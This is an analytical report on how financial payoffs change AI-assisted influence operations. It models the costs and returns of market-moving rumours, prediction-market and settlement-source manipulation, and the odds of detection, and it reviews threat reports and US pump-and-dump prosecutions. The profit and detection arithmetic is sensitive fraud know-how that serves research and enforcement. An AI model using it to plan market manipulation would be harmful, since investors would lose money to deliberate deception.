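# How financial payoffs change the economics of AI-enabled influence operations

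## Influence operations and the ways they can earn money

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Its operators may hide who they are, spread claims they know to be false, or both. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues used almost the same definition in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* (2023), an early study of how propagandists might use text-generating AI. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses more political wording in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes attempts to "manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes". The broader definition also covers false claims aimed at, for example, a few thousand stock traders.

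In the familiar kind of influence operation, a state, political party or private client pays to change what an audience thinks. A campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 had that kind of aim, although OpenAI did not establish who paid for it. Operators who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose "sovereignty" index favoured Russia. OpenAI describes no way for the operators to make money from readers who believed them. Some sponsors appear to hire contractors. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) covers another campaign from Russia, which looked to OpenAI's investigators like the work of a marketing company. Such a contractor normally earns a fee whether or not anyone changes their mind.

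A self-paying operation does not need a sponsor because its operator earns a payoff, meaning money made from the content's effects. The operator buys shares or places a bet, then spreads a claim intended to make them worth more. The operator also gets a quick measure, in dollars, of whether the content worked, which political propagandists rarely have. Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online rumours, argues in *Manufactured Odds* (2026) that content farms that used to rely on advertising clicks can now also bet on the outcomes their articles promote.

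In practice the two kinds overlap. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) points out that advertising income lowers running costs even for campaigns whose main purpose is not profit, and helps them survive when a platform removes some of their accounts.

Goldstein and colleagues forecast that language models would make influence operations cheaper and available to new actors. As of late 2026, one person can generate fluent posts, articles, images and fake videos of well-known people for almost nothing. Software can also do some of the organising. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes simulations in which AI agents coordinated a campaign on a mock social network without human guidance.

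All of that lowers the content cost, the cost of writing or generating the material. Getting people to see and believe it is a separate expense, the distribution cost, which covers accounts, advertising and borrowed credibility. In the Burke Institute campaign, OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, so the text cost next to nothing even without AI, yet typical posts drew few views. Buying an audience can be cheap but is unreliable. When NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, paid for fake comments on advertising posts, Instagram had 340% of the expected number after 72 hours, X about 25%, YouTube about 21% and TikTok none.

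### How the money comes in

Four of the five main payoffs depend on a position, a holding that gains or loses value as a price or outcome changes.

The oldest way to earn money from an influence operation is to drive up the price of a share the operator already owns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes in *Pump and Dump Schemes* how promoters push up a stock with false or misleading statements, then sell their own holdings to the people who believed them. Suppose an operator buys 100,000 shares of a small company at $1, spreads a false takeover story, and sells at an average of $1.40 while people still believe it. He makes $40,000 before costs. If the price then falls back to $1, his buyers together lose the same $40,000. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warns in *Pump and dump schemes* that AI-generated videos of trusted public figures are increasingly used to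 find such buyers.

A short position makes money when a share price falls. The trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys replacements to return to the lender. In the example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, someone who shorts a share at $60 and buys it back at $40 earns $20, less fees and interest. If the share rises to $80 instead, the trader loses $20. The most the trader can gain is the original $60, since a price cannot go below zero, but the possible loss is unlimited. An operator who shorts a company before spreading a damaging rumour therefore risks a large loss if the rumour fails and good news raises the price.

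Futures extend the same idea to oil, wheat, currencies and share indexes. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Most traders close their contracts before delivery, according to *Futures Market Basics* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States. One US crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels, so each one-cent move in the oil price changes its value by $10, as CME Group's *Calculating Futures Contract Profit or Loss* shows. A trader who has sold ten contracts gains $10,000 if oil drops by a dollar and loses $10,000 if it rises by a dollar. A false report of a ceasefire could earn that trader money even if it lowered the oil price only slightly. Because traders put down only a deposit, they can lose more than they first invested.

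On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In an example from the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a contract on whether more than eight inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day costs 75 cents and pays $1 if it does, so the buyer makes 25 cents or loses 75. The best-known exchanges are Polymarket and Kalshi. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that US-registered exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Each contract lets people make money from a question that may previously have had no price, such as whether a particular chief executive will resign. Prediction markets are still small compared with older markets. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts 2025 trading on registered prediction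 markets at over $25 billion, against a notional value of around $31 trillion for the futures market.

Operators can earn money from advertising and creator payouts without risking capital on a market price. Website owners earn a little each time someone loads a page with advertisements, and social networks pay some account holders for the audiences they draw. X's Original Content Rewards Program pays for original posts that Premium subscribers see on their home timelines. If a site earns $4 per thousand views, an invented story with 500,000 views brings in $2,000. Each view earns the same amount whether or not the reader believes the story.

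### Odds, settlement and exit

Traders read the price of a prediction-market contract as a probability. On Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so a price of 65 cents implies a chance of roughly 65%. This reading is reasonable when many informed people trade, but in a thin market, with few traders and little money, the price may reflect only the last large order.

The settlement source is the report, map, sensor or official statement that decides which side wins. Polymarket requires each market to name its source in advance, along with an end date and rules for unclear cases. In most of its markets, anyone may then propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to object. If nobody does, the outcome stands. After two rounds of objections, the decision goes to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, and the whole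 process takes four to six days. A bet may therefore depend on the wording of a rule, a web page or a token-holder vote, any of which can produce a result that doesn't match what happened.

Exit means selling a position before the truth comes out or the exchange settles the bet. The seller of a pumped-up share depends entirely on exiting and may have little time to do it. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, notes in *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams* that the selling and the crash can take seconds. An operator who holds a bet can either sell it or wait for settlement. Suppose he spends $2,000 on 10,000 contracts at 20 cents, and a false rumour raises the price to 35 cents. Selling at once, if there are enough buyers at that price, brings in $3,500, a profit of $1,500. If he waits and the event does not occur, he loses the $2,000. He therefore needs to exit before settlement unless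 he has also changed the event itself or the source used to settle the bet.

### What the operator tries to change

A price is the quickest thing for an influence operation to change, and it has to move for only a few minutes. The operator needs one specific, surprising claim that seems to come from a source traders trust, such as a company or a news agency, and that spreads faster than they can check it. A convincing source matters more than the number of posts. The claim will probably be discredited within the day, and the operator has to trade around it, so a broker or exchange will have a record of an account that bought just before the news and sold during it. The operator also takes ordinary market risk, since unrelated news can push the price the other way before he sells.

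An operator can also reverse the usual order and move a market price in order to persuade people. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* (2026) describes how a single six-figure order could shift the odds in a thin market on whether a government will fall. Friendly accounts would then cite the new odds as neutral evidence that the government is in trouble. The operator may lose the stake and still consider it well spent, like money spent on advertising. This is a scenario, not a documented case.

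Changing the event itself is slower and harder. The content has to make people act, for example by withdrawing their deposits, staying away from the polls, or pressing a board to dismiss its chairman. That usually takes sustained persuasion of a particular group, as in sponsored political campaigns, and the result is uncertain because many other things affect the same event. If the operation succeeds, though, the gain lasts after the lie is exposed. If a false story about a bank causes a real run, the bank's shares stay down after everyone learns the story was false. US law treats the events behind many of these contracts as occurrences "beyond the control of the parties", which is no longer true when an operator can bring the event about. The operator also does damage far outside the market, which gives police and prosecutors more reason to look for them.

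An attack on a bet's settlement source may need to influence only one person. If a bet depends on a published map, a weather station or a single reporter's account, the operator can target that source with a forged document, a misleading edit or pressure on the person responsible, without changing the event or what the public believes. The cost of content and the size of its audience hardly matter. The operator's risk is that few people could have carried out the attack, and that the losing bettors have money at stake and good reason to dispute the result. Shares do not carry this danger because no source settles them. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal would count unclear or unverifiable settlement criteria against certain sensitive contracts, such as those on war.

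An operator who wants attention needs people to look at the content and cares little whether they believe it. The content is plentiful, emotional and timely, which is what generative AI produces most cheaply. Alethea observes that lists of open bets now help these operators choose subjects by showing which uncertain questions people will put money on. It found surges of articles and videos around bets on Apple's chief executive leaving and on a Beyond Meat bankruptcy. It doesn't claim a causal link, and ordinary interest in the same news would produce much the same pattern. Each item earns little, and the usual penalty is losing an account or advertising income. Someone who runs a site publishing this content can keep going for years on sums too small to interest a market manipulator.

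### The difference from insider trading

An insider trader knows something true that the public does not, and trades on it in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. He spreads nothing false and usually has good reason to stay silent. According to the Atlantic Council, Israeli authorities indicted at least two people in February 2026 for using classified intelligence to bet on Polymarket. If those bets moved the odds, they moved them towards the truth. An influence operator may know no more than anyone else about the company or war he is betting on, and he profits by moving a price away from the truth or by changing the facts to suit his bet. Alethea calls this the "mirror-image problem" of insider trading. In the United States, the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids the insider's trading as misuse of confidential information and the operator's scheme as fraud or manipulation.

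Trading on leaked knowledge and trading on a false rumour leave different traces. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that in the last twelve hours before certain markets closed, traders placed more long-shot bets on the outcome that won than on the outcome that lost, as would be expected if some of them had leaked knowledge. A trader who has spread a false rumour should instead sell as the price rises and hold nothing at settlement. An operator who manages to change the event or the settlement source is harder to distinguish from an insider, because he too will hold an unlikely bet that wins. A single operation can also combine insider trading with influence. The Atlantic Council imagines an intelligence service that reads a company's stolen email, bets on what it learns, and then publicises the movement in the odds as a sign of what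 is coming.

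## The attacker's costs and returns

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was one of the first attempts to estimate how much AI would save a propagandist. It compared the cost of short social media posts that people write with the cost of posts that a language model generates, with or without a human to check them.

### The price of a post

Musser took the cost of human labour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll farms", offices whose employees post propaganda under false names. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and managers expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. Dividing the hourly wage, w, by the number of posts a worker writes in an hour, L, gives a cost per post of between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. For an AI-generated post, the operator pays only to run the model, which Musser calls the inference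 cost, IC, and estimates at between $0.0006 and $0.024.

Full automation is plainly cheaper on these figures. In 2023, though, Musser doubted that most operators would let a model post unsupervised, because many campaigns depend on consistent, good-quality posts. The main calculation therefore has a person review every draft. In it, α is how many times faster someone can produce and review a draft than write a post from scratch, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. AI with a reviewer costs less than writing by hand when

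(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

The part in brackets is the cost of one draft. Dividing it by p spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the usable ones.

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, at 40 cents each. If she can review AI drafts six times faster than she writes posts, she reviews 90 an hour at just under 7 cents each, plus a cent for the model. If half the drafts are usable, a finished post costs about 15 cents. If only one in five is usable, it costs 38 cents, slightly less than writing it herself, and at one in six it costs 46 cents, which is more.

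Musser had no direct evidence for α and borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI code suggestions. Across 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, AI began to save money on average once about 25% of drafts were usable. The 95% range for this threshold was wide, from 12% to 51%, mostly because α was uncertain. With 75% of drafts usable, an operator saved about two-thirds of the cost of writing, or roughly $3 million over 10 million posts. With a highly reliable model, the savings reached about 70%.

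Model prices have changed since 2023, but this hardly affects the result. If a model in 2026 costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge by), a 40-token post costs $0.0004. Even if the model first generates 2,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the post costs about 2 cents, which is still within Musser's range. The reviewer's time matters more, and some operators now use almost none. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a single operator in Bangladesh whose program generated 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube weeks ahead.

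Musser's model covers only content, leaving out accounts, reach, trading and punishment. It also gives the operator no income, so it can show how to run a campaign more cheaply but not whether the campaign is worth running. *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang, 2025) gives manipulators a return in a simulated economy with taxes and a regulator. But it combines all their spending into a single term, so it can't separate the effect of cheap text from that of cheap reach.

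### Adding the payoff

For an operator who holds a position, a simple estimate is

expected profit = q × S × r − C − D − T − d × F

Here q is the chance that the falsehood works, S is the size of the position in dollars, and r is the gain on the position if the falsehood works. C is the content cost and D is the distribution cost. T is the cost of trading, meaning fees and the gap between the buying and selling price. The last term is the chance of being caught, d, multiplied by the penalty, F.

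Suppose an operator with a $10,000 position expects a 20% gain if his rumour succeeds, and gives it a 5% chance. His expected return is 5% of $2,000, or $100. At Musser's average price, 200 handwritten posts cost $88, while 200 fully automated posts cost about $2, at about a cent each. Leaving aside distribution and trading costs, AI raises his expected profit from $12 to about $98. With a $1 million position and the same odds, the expected return is $10,000, and the same saving of about $86 is less than 1% of it.

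Now add a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty, which costs $500 on average.

| | $10,000 position | $1 million position |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $100 | $10,000 |
| Profit, handwritten posts | $12 | $9,912 |
| Profit, AI posts | $98 | $9,998 |
| Handwritten posts, after expected penalty | −$488 | $9,412 |
| AI posts, after expected penalty | −$402 | $9,498 |

In this example, profit depends on the size of the position and the risk of punishment, and hardly at all on the price of the text. The large scheme makes money and the small one loses money at either text price.

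The $1 million column overstates the operator's returns. Selling $1 million of a small company's shares pushes the price down, so r shrinks as S grows. Positions of that size need a large, busy market, where one false claim has less effect and q is probably lower.

The formula also assumes that a failed rumour costs the attacker only his expenses, which is roughly true if he holds shares that he can sell at the price he paid. He can lose more on a bet. The bettor who put $2,000 into contracts at 20 cents stood to make $1,500 from his rumour. If the rumour fails and he sells at 18 cents, he loses $200, so he breaks even when the rumour works about 12% of the time. If he can't find a buyer and the contracts expire worthless, he loses the whole $2,000, and the rumour has to work 57% of the time for him to break even.

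### The chance of being caught

A regulator may confiscate the profit as well as imposing a fine. If the scheme earns G, the operator keeps it with probability 1 − d and pays F with probability d, so his expected profit is (1 − d) × G − d × F. This falls to zero when

d = G / (G + F)

which is the break-even detection rate. An operator who makes $10,000 and risks a $30,000 fine on top of losing it breaks even at 25%. Only the ratio of the fine to the gain matters. A fine equal to the gain puts the break-even rate at 50%, and a fine of ten times the gain puts it at about 9%. Chinese fines for market rumours supply real values for both G and F.

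That calculation assumes the scheme is certain to work. Investigators can also catch an operator whose rumour failed, so before he starts he should use his expected gain, q × G, in place of G. With a $50,000 fine, the break-even rate is about 0.2% for the $10,000 position, where the expected gain is $100, and about 17% for the $1 million position. Subtracting the content cost from the numerator shows that AI makes little difference. On the large position, handwritten posts lower the break-even rate from 16.7% to 16.5%. On the small one they lower it from 0.2% to 0.02%, a larger proportional drop, but both rates are so low that almost any enforcement would deter him.

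This assumes that the fine can be collected. If the operator lives where no regulator or court can reach him, F is close to zero and the break-even rate approaches 100%.

### What AI changes besides the text

The expected return is most sensitive to q. Raising q from 5% to 10% adds $100 to the expected return on the small position, which is more than the saving on text, and $10,000 to the return on the large one. There is some evidence that AI text can persuade. Musser cites an experiment in which articles from GPT-3, a 2020 model, changed readers' opinions on political subjects and, after light editing, did so better than real propaganda articles. Models have improved a great deal since. But the experiment measured the opinions of people who had the article in front of them, while a trader who sees a takeover rumour has only minutes and judges it largely by its apparent source.

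AI can also help to fake a source, at least for small audiences. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, an operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not know the account was AI-assisted. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once. An audience that small would hardly matter to a political campaign, but it could be enough for an attack on a settlement source.

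AI reduces only part of the cost of distribution. Operators now use it to write the software that runs fake accounts. Anthropic traced a platform that managed about 1,000 of these accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters, to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably working for a Chinese contractor, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several social networks. The simulated agents coordinated a campaign on a mock network without guidance, which suggests that running accounts could take even less labour. But software does not supply accounts that people already follow or trust, and those are the expensive part of D.

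Using a model could raise or lower d. Musser notes that investigators often find networks by spotting copied text, and a model can word every post differently. But the company that runs the model can see an operation while its operators are still building it. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute started with AI-generated posts, which led to the website and the rest of the campaign. Coordination also leaves traces. Anthropic noticed that a network of fake news sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

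Losing an AI account is a small penalty. Musser assumed that replacing one takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth about $7 on average. For a model with 75% usable output, the AI company would need about a 4% chance of catching misuse in each draft before propagandists went back to writing by hand. Even that would not deter them from using AI if they could switch to a model that anyone can download, since nobody can monitor how people use it. An operator with a position to sell has more to fear from his broker's records. AI does not remove those records, give him capital, or reduce his trading costs, so S and T do not change.

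### Reach

Many researchers doubt that cheap content matters much, because writing was never the hard part of an influence operation. Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, argues in *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) that AI changes the supply of content, but real communities still decide whether to accept it. DiResta reached the same view from cases in 2024, writing in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that without real people to like and share the material, "there is little capacity for impact." Musser makes a version of the argument too, noting that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

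The threat reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly bear this out. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika review of well-documented Russian, Chinese and other campaigns, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but that quality remained low and few real people engaged with the output. Anthropic's 2026 report on nine operations found that most of their content drew little or no authentic engagement. The largest by volume belonged to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites and used more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on them. Anthropic put it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads in six steps. Category One means that the content stayed in one community on one platform. OpenAI rated the two Chinese campaigns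 in its June 2026 report Category One.

These companies often find operations early and shut them down, so some of the low numbers reflect campaigns that had no time to grow. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* avoids part of that problem by studying inauthentic pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. A typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. At that rate, the 200 posts in the example above would get between 4 and 67 engagements. About 15 pro-Russia accounts a year averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, or around 4,000 for the same 200 posts.

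A batch of tweets from early 2026 shows where the difference might come from. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets with different wording are not a controlled experiment, but they all came from the same prompt, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower counts mattered more than the use of AI.

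Operations that did reach the public usually did so through outlets that already had an audience. The widest authentic reach in Anthropic's report came through state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast the operation's material daily. Two campaigns in OpenAI's February 2026 report had almost no success on social media but placed articles on real news sites in Argentina and Africa. One campaign used a made-up academic called Manuel Godsin, whose byline appeared on 53 articles.

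The most successful operation that OpenAI has disrupted used AI sparingly. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) exposed a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first that OpenAI had rated Category Five, and its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, which were some of the operation's most useful material, but most of its credibility came from human work.

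This kind of credibility is expensive. The Rybar operator also used ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa that involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. DiResta mentions a $2 million operation aimed at members of the US Congress. Saving a few thousand dollars on writing is minor compared with these sums.

The main counterexample comes from YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that published AI-made political videos styled as news reports, some of it invented. The channels drew nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers. YouTube itself delivered this audience, and the operators got it partly by producing videos in volume. Such views are much less useful to a trader, who needs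 viewers to buy or sell something specific that day.

The evidence from political campaigns may also understate what an operator can do when his campaign pays for itself, because he may not need many people. He could sell $12,000 of a thinly traded share to a dozen buyers with $1,000 each. On Two Six's range, 200 posts would draw between four and 67 reactions. Sixty-seven might be enough to find a dozen buyers, but four would not.

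An attacker who makes money from an operation can also spend his earnings on reach, whereas a sponsored campaign has only its budget. A romance scam in Cambodia, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, worked this way. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and sent those who responded first to an AI chatbot and then to human operators. Their messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Similar advertisements could find buyers for a worthless share, although this scam did not try to move a market. NATO StratCom COE bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and found that manipulating advertisements costs more than buying ordinary fake engagement but is still fairly cheap.

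### Many cheap attempts

If most content fails, an operator who can produce it almost for free can try more often. Anthropic makes this argument about hacking, where automation cuts the attacker's costs and leaves the possible winnings about the same, so targets that used to be too small become worth attacking. The same reasoning applies to rumours. On the $10,000 position, before the costs of distribution, trading and penalties, a handwritten campaign has to work 4.4% of the time to cover its cost, compared with 0.1% for an AI-written one.

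Suppose the operator keeps the same position and releases 20 different rumours about it, each with a 5% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and his expected gain is about $1,280. Twenty handwritten campaigns would cost $1,760, so he would lose money on average, while 20 AI campaigns would cost $40 and leave him an expected profit of about $1,240.

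Spreading 20 rumours is profitable only if the other costs and risks stay small. Spending $65 on accounts or advertising for each rumour would wipe out the expected profit. The rumours' chances of success are probably not independent either, since people who have just seen one false takeover story about a company will be slower to believe the next. If each rumour carries a 1% risk of being caught, the operator has an 18% chance of being caught at least once. At that risk, a $50,000 penalty costs him about $9,100 on average, seven times his expected gain. He avoids that cost if no regulator can reach him, or if he can repeat the scheme under new names faster than anyone can trace the trades.

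## Pump-and-dump schemes aimed at US investors from China

On 30 June 2026, federal prosecutors in New York asked a court to let the government keep more than $19.5 million in cash and stock. They traced it to pump-and-dump schemes in CTRL Group and Dreamland, two small Hong Kong companies listed on Nasdaq (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims*, 2026).

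A civil forfeiture complaint is a lawsuit against the money itself, so prosecutors can win without convicting anyone. Its claims are allegations, and so are those in the criminal indictments of people who promoted two similar stocks in 2025, China Liberal Education and Ostin Technology. But investigators had the brokerage records, so they could report who sold, when and at what price.

### How the sellers got their shares

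The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Civil Complaint for Forfeiture* (2026) describes the trades of ten accounts that held shares in CTRL, a company that promotes mobile games. CTRL went public in January 2025 at $4 a share. Most of the accounts bought over the next seven weeks, and they paid an average of about $5.60 for the shares they later sold at the height of the promotion. The account holders gave different home addresses, but login records linked eight of the accounts through shared internet addresses or computers.

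In the China Liberal and Ostin cases, the shares came from the companies themselves. China Liberal, a loss-making education business, risked losing its Nasdaq listing because its shares traded below $1. In December 2024 it merged every 15 shares into one, which raised the price and left about 29 million shares. It then issued 240 million new shares, supposedly at $0.60 each, and did not report them to the SEC until 27 January 2025. By then six people from Malaysia and Taiwan had begun selling new shares through US brokers, and a seventh followed two days later. The seven received 55 million of the new shares, almost twice as many as investors thought existed in total.

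Ostin, a Nanjing display-screen maker, gave its insiders an even better price. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), 15 investors paid $5 million in April 2025 for 9 million shares plus warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price). In May the company let them swap the warrants for another 71 million shares at no charge. This gave them about 75% of the publicly traded class of shares at roughly 6 cents each, when the market price was $3.12. Prosecutors charged Ostin's co-chief executive, Lai Kui Sen, and Yan Zhao, a financial adviser who had directed clients' sales of two other Chinese stocks around the time those stocks crashed.

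### How promoters found and coached buyers

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), which concerns China Liberal, gives the fullest account of the recruiting. From September 2024, Facebook and Instagram ads offered investment advice. Some promoted investment clubs supposedly connected with celebrities and famous investors, according to the *China Liberal Education Holdings complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by people who lost money. Clicking an ad led to a private WhatsApp group run by "advisers" who claimed to work for real US firms but were in China.

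One victim, whom prosecutors call Individual A, answered a Facebook advertisement on 14 November 2024. For about ten weeks, someone claiming to be an assistant at a Chicago advisory firm sent A investment tips and friendly messages. On 22 January 2025 the assistant told A to buy China Liberal at $5.37 and expect a return of up to 380% within 20 to 30 trading days. Over the next few days the assistant raised the buying price, advised A to sell other stocks to raise cash, and shared "confidential" news of a takeover that would push the shares above $25. On 29 January the assistant told A to keep holding the shares. A had bought about 174,560 shares, which cost just over $1 million at the prices the assistant set.

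Another victim had been talking since September to someone posing as an adviser from a Boston firm. The victim refused to buy on the first day but bought 1,800 shares on the second. The adviser had promised to cover any losses during a trial period, as in an earlier case. The SEC Office of Inspector General describes WhatsApp advisers who promised returns of 300–500% and full compensation for losses.

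In that earlier case, the promoters invented firms instead of impersonating real ones. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice charged a Hong Kong businessman, Su, with filing false investment-adviser forms with the SEC for sham companies. The forms could make a company look genuine to an investor who checked whether it was registered. While the supposed advisers recommended one stock, foreign brokerage accounts sold up to $211 million of it, and on 17 April 2024 its price fell by about 88%. Regulators put losses across the stocks these firms recommended in the "hundreds of millions", according to Investment Executive's *Fake advisory firms in ramp and dump scam*.

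The Ostin promoters also controlled what members of their groups saw. They demanded screenshots as proof of purchase and removed anyone who refused or raised doubts. Ilay Gordon and six other investors add details in their *Shareholder Class Action Complaint* (2026), which draws on information from more than 235 victims. Some groups had hundreds of members, and promoters posing as fellow investors described how much they had bought. Several victims said that the promoters had first recommended legitimate stocks that made small profits. A 20-page market report supported a false story that a large screen manufacturer was about to buy Ostin.

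Like covert influence operations, these schemes use false personas, coordinated accounts and weeks of building trust before anyone asks for anything. Removing sceptics makes a small group look unanimous, an effect that networks of fake accounts try to create in public. A US official, announcing a fund for China Liberal's victims, called the scheme "a coordinated act of both social and market manipulation". The promoters could also see from each screenshot who had acted and how much they had spent.

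CTRL's promoters worked more openly. In late May and early June 2025, accounts on X, Reddit and other sites posted hundreds of identical comments about the stock, some linking to a Discord chat group that claimed to offer investment advice. Others advertised WhatsApp groups and said their earlier tip had already gained 353%.

Promoters use much the same methods in Asia. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) calls the scheme a "ramp and dump" and has warned of impostors posing as well-known stock commentators, according to Finance Magnates' *Fake Investment Gurus Strike Again, Lure Victims Into Manipulated Trades, SFC Warns*. Charltons' *Hong Kong SFC obtains court order to freeze up to HK$85.2 million* describes one case in which the regulator obtained such a freeze. Singapore's police received 21 reports of these scams between July and early September 2026, according to Chen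 (2026), *21 cases of ‘pump-and-dump’ stock market manipulation scams recorded in two months*. Victims of one scheme involving a Hong Kong-listed company lost more than $700,000.

### When the insiders sold

Insiders began selling China Liberal shares the same day the advisers told their clients to buy. On 22 January, Individual A had instructions to pay $5.37, and three of the insiders' accounts sold 22 million shares at an average of $5.36. The next day, the advisers recommended $6.20 to one victim and $6.60 to the other, and a fourth account sold 9.3 million shares at an average of $6.17. By giving clients both a day and a price, the advisers supplied buyers for the insiders' orders. One account sold 4.9 million shares for $26 million within half an hour.

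On 23 January, one broker blocked four of the accounts from selling. Over the following days, their holders entered and quickly cancelled more than 2,500 orders to buy a total of 56 million shares, which made demand look strong. On 29 January, the seventh account, at a different broker, sold 7.3 million shares in 20 minutes for $57 million.

The seven accounts sold 52.7 million shares for about $308 million. On 30 January, once market data included the 240 million new shares, the price fell from $7.75 to $0.148, leaving Individual A's shares worth about $26,000. In its indictment of the account holders, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) says more than 600 US investors lost nearly everything they had put into the stock.

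| | China Liberal | Ostin | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' cost per share | $0.60 | about $0.06 | about $5.60 |
| Average sale price before the crash | about $5.85 | about $5.30 (four sellers) | about $13 |
| Price before the crash | $7.75 | $9.40 | $54.91 |
| Price after the crash | $0.148 | $0.55 | $5.76 |
| Time between the two prices | one day | same day | two days |
| Insiders' proceeds | $308 million | over $110 million | $10.6 million |

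The government later won forfeiture of about $214 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney’s Office in Chicago Obtains Forfeiture of $214 Million*. That leaves about $94 million, or $61 million if the insiders actually paid $0.60 for each share. The scheme could have made money even after the government took 70% of the proceeds, leaving aside the cost of recruiting and the risk of prison.

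The CTRL accounts lost less money, or at least lost it later. Their holders withdrew about $8.3 million by 11 June 2025, within a week of the last sales, although some of that money came from other trades. Their broker did not freeze the accounts until February 2026, and the government seized the $10.3 million still in them.

### Why they choose small companies

A small company's share price moves easily because few of its shares change hands. On 2 June 2025, the day before CTRL's price surged, about 63,000 of its shares traded, worth roughly $300,000. Individual A spent more than that amount on China Liberal in one day.

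The same lack of trading makes it hard to sell the shares afterwards. The ten CTRL accounts sold about 804,000 shares between 3 and 5 June. The stock had averaged 17,000 shares a day over the previous two and a half months, so at that pace the accounts would have needed 47 days to sell, even if nobody else had sold any. The promotion therefore had to bring in buyers as well as raise the price. On 3 June some 44 million CTRL shares traded, almost three times the number in existence, which means many must have changed hands several times.

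Even so, the ten accounts received only about a quarter of what their shares would have fetched at the $54.91 peak. One got nearly $50 a share but had only 7,066 shares to sell. Others with 70,000 to 100,000 shares waited until 5 June to sell and averaged between $7.67 and $9.53 a share. Together the accounts made up only about 1% of the three days' trading, so their sales alone do not explain the crash. Other sellers, possibly including accounts that investigators have not traced, sold far more.

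The Ostin insiders spread their sales over about six weeks and still could not sell all their shares. One of them sold 2 million shares at about $5 each, then had to sell his last 809,227 for 46 cents each after the crash. The four sellers whose trades prosecutors listed averaged about $5.30 a share before the crash. If the other insiders got the same average price, the group's $110 million came from about 21 million shares, leaving almost three-quarters of its 80 million shares unsold when the price collapsed.

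China Liberal's insiders did better because their advisers coordinated the buying, and perhaps because investors did not know how many shares existed. But secrecy wasn't essential, since Ostin's share price kept rising for another six weeks after the company disclosed its new share count on 12 May 2025.

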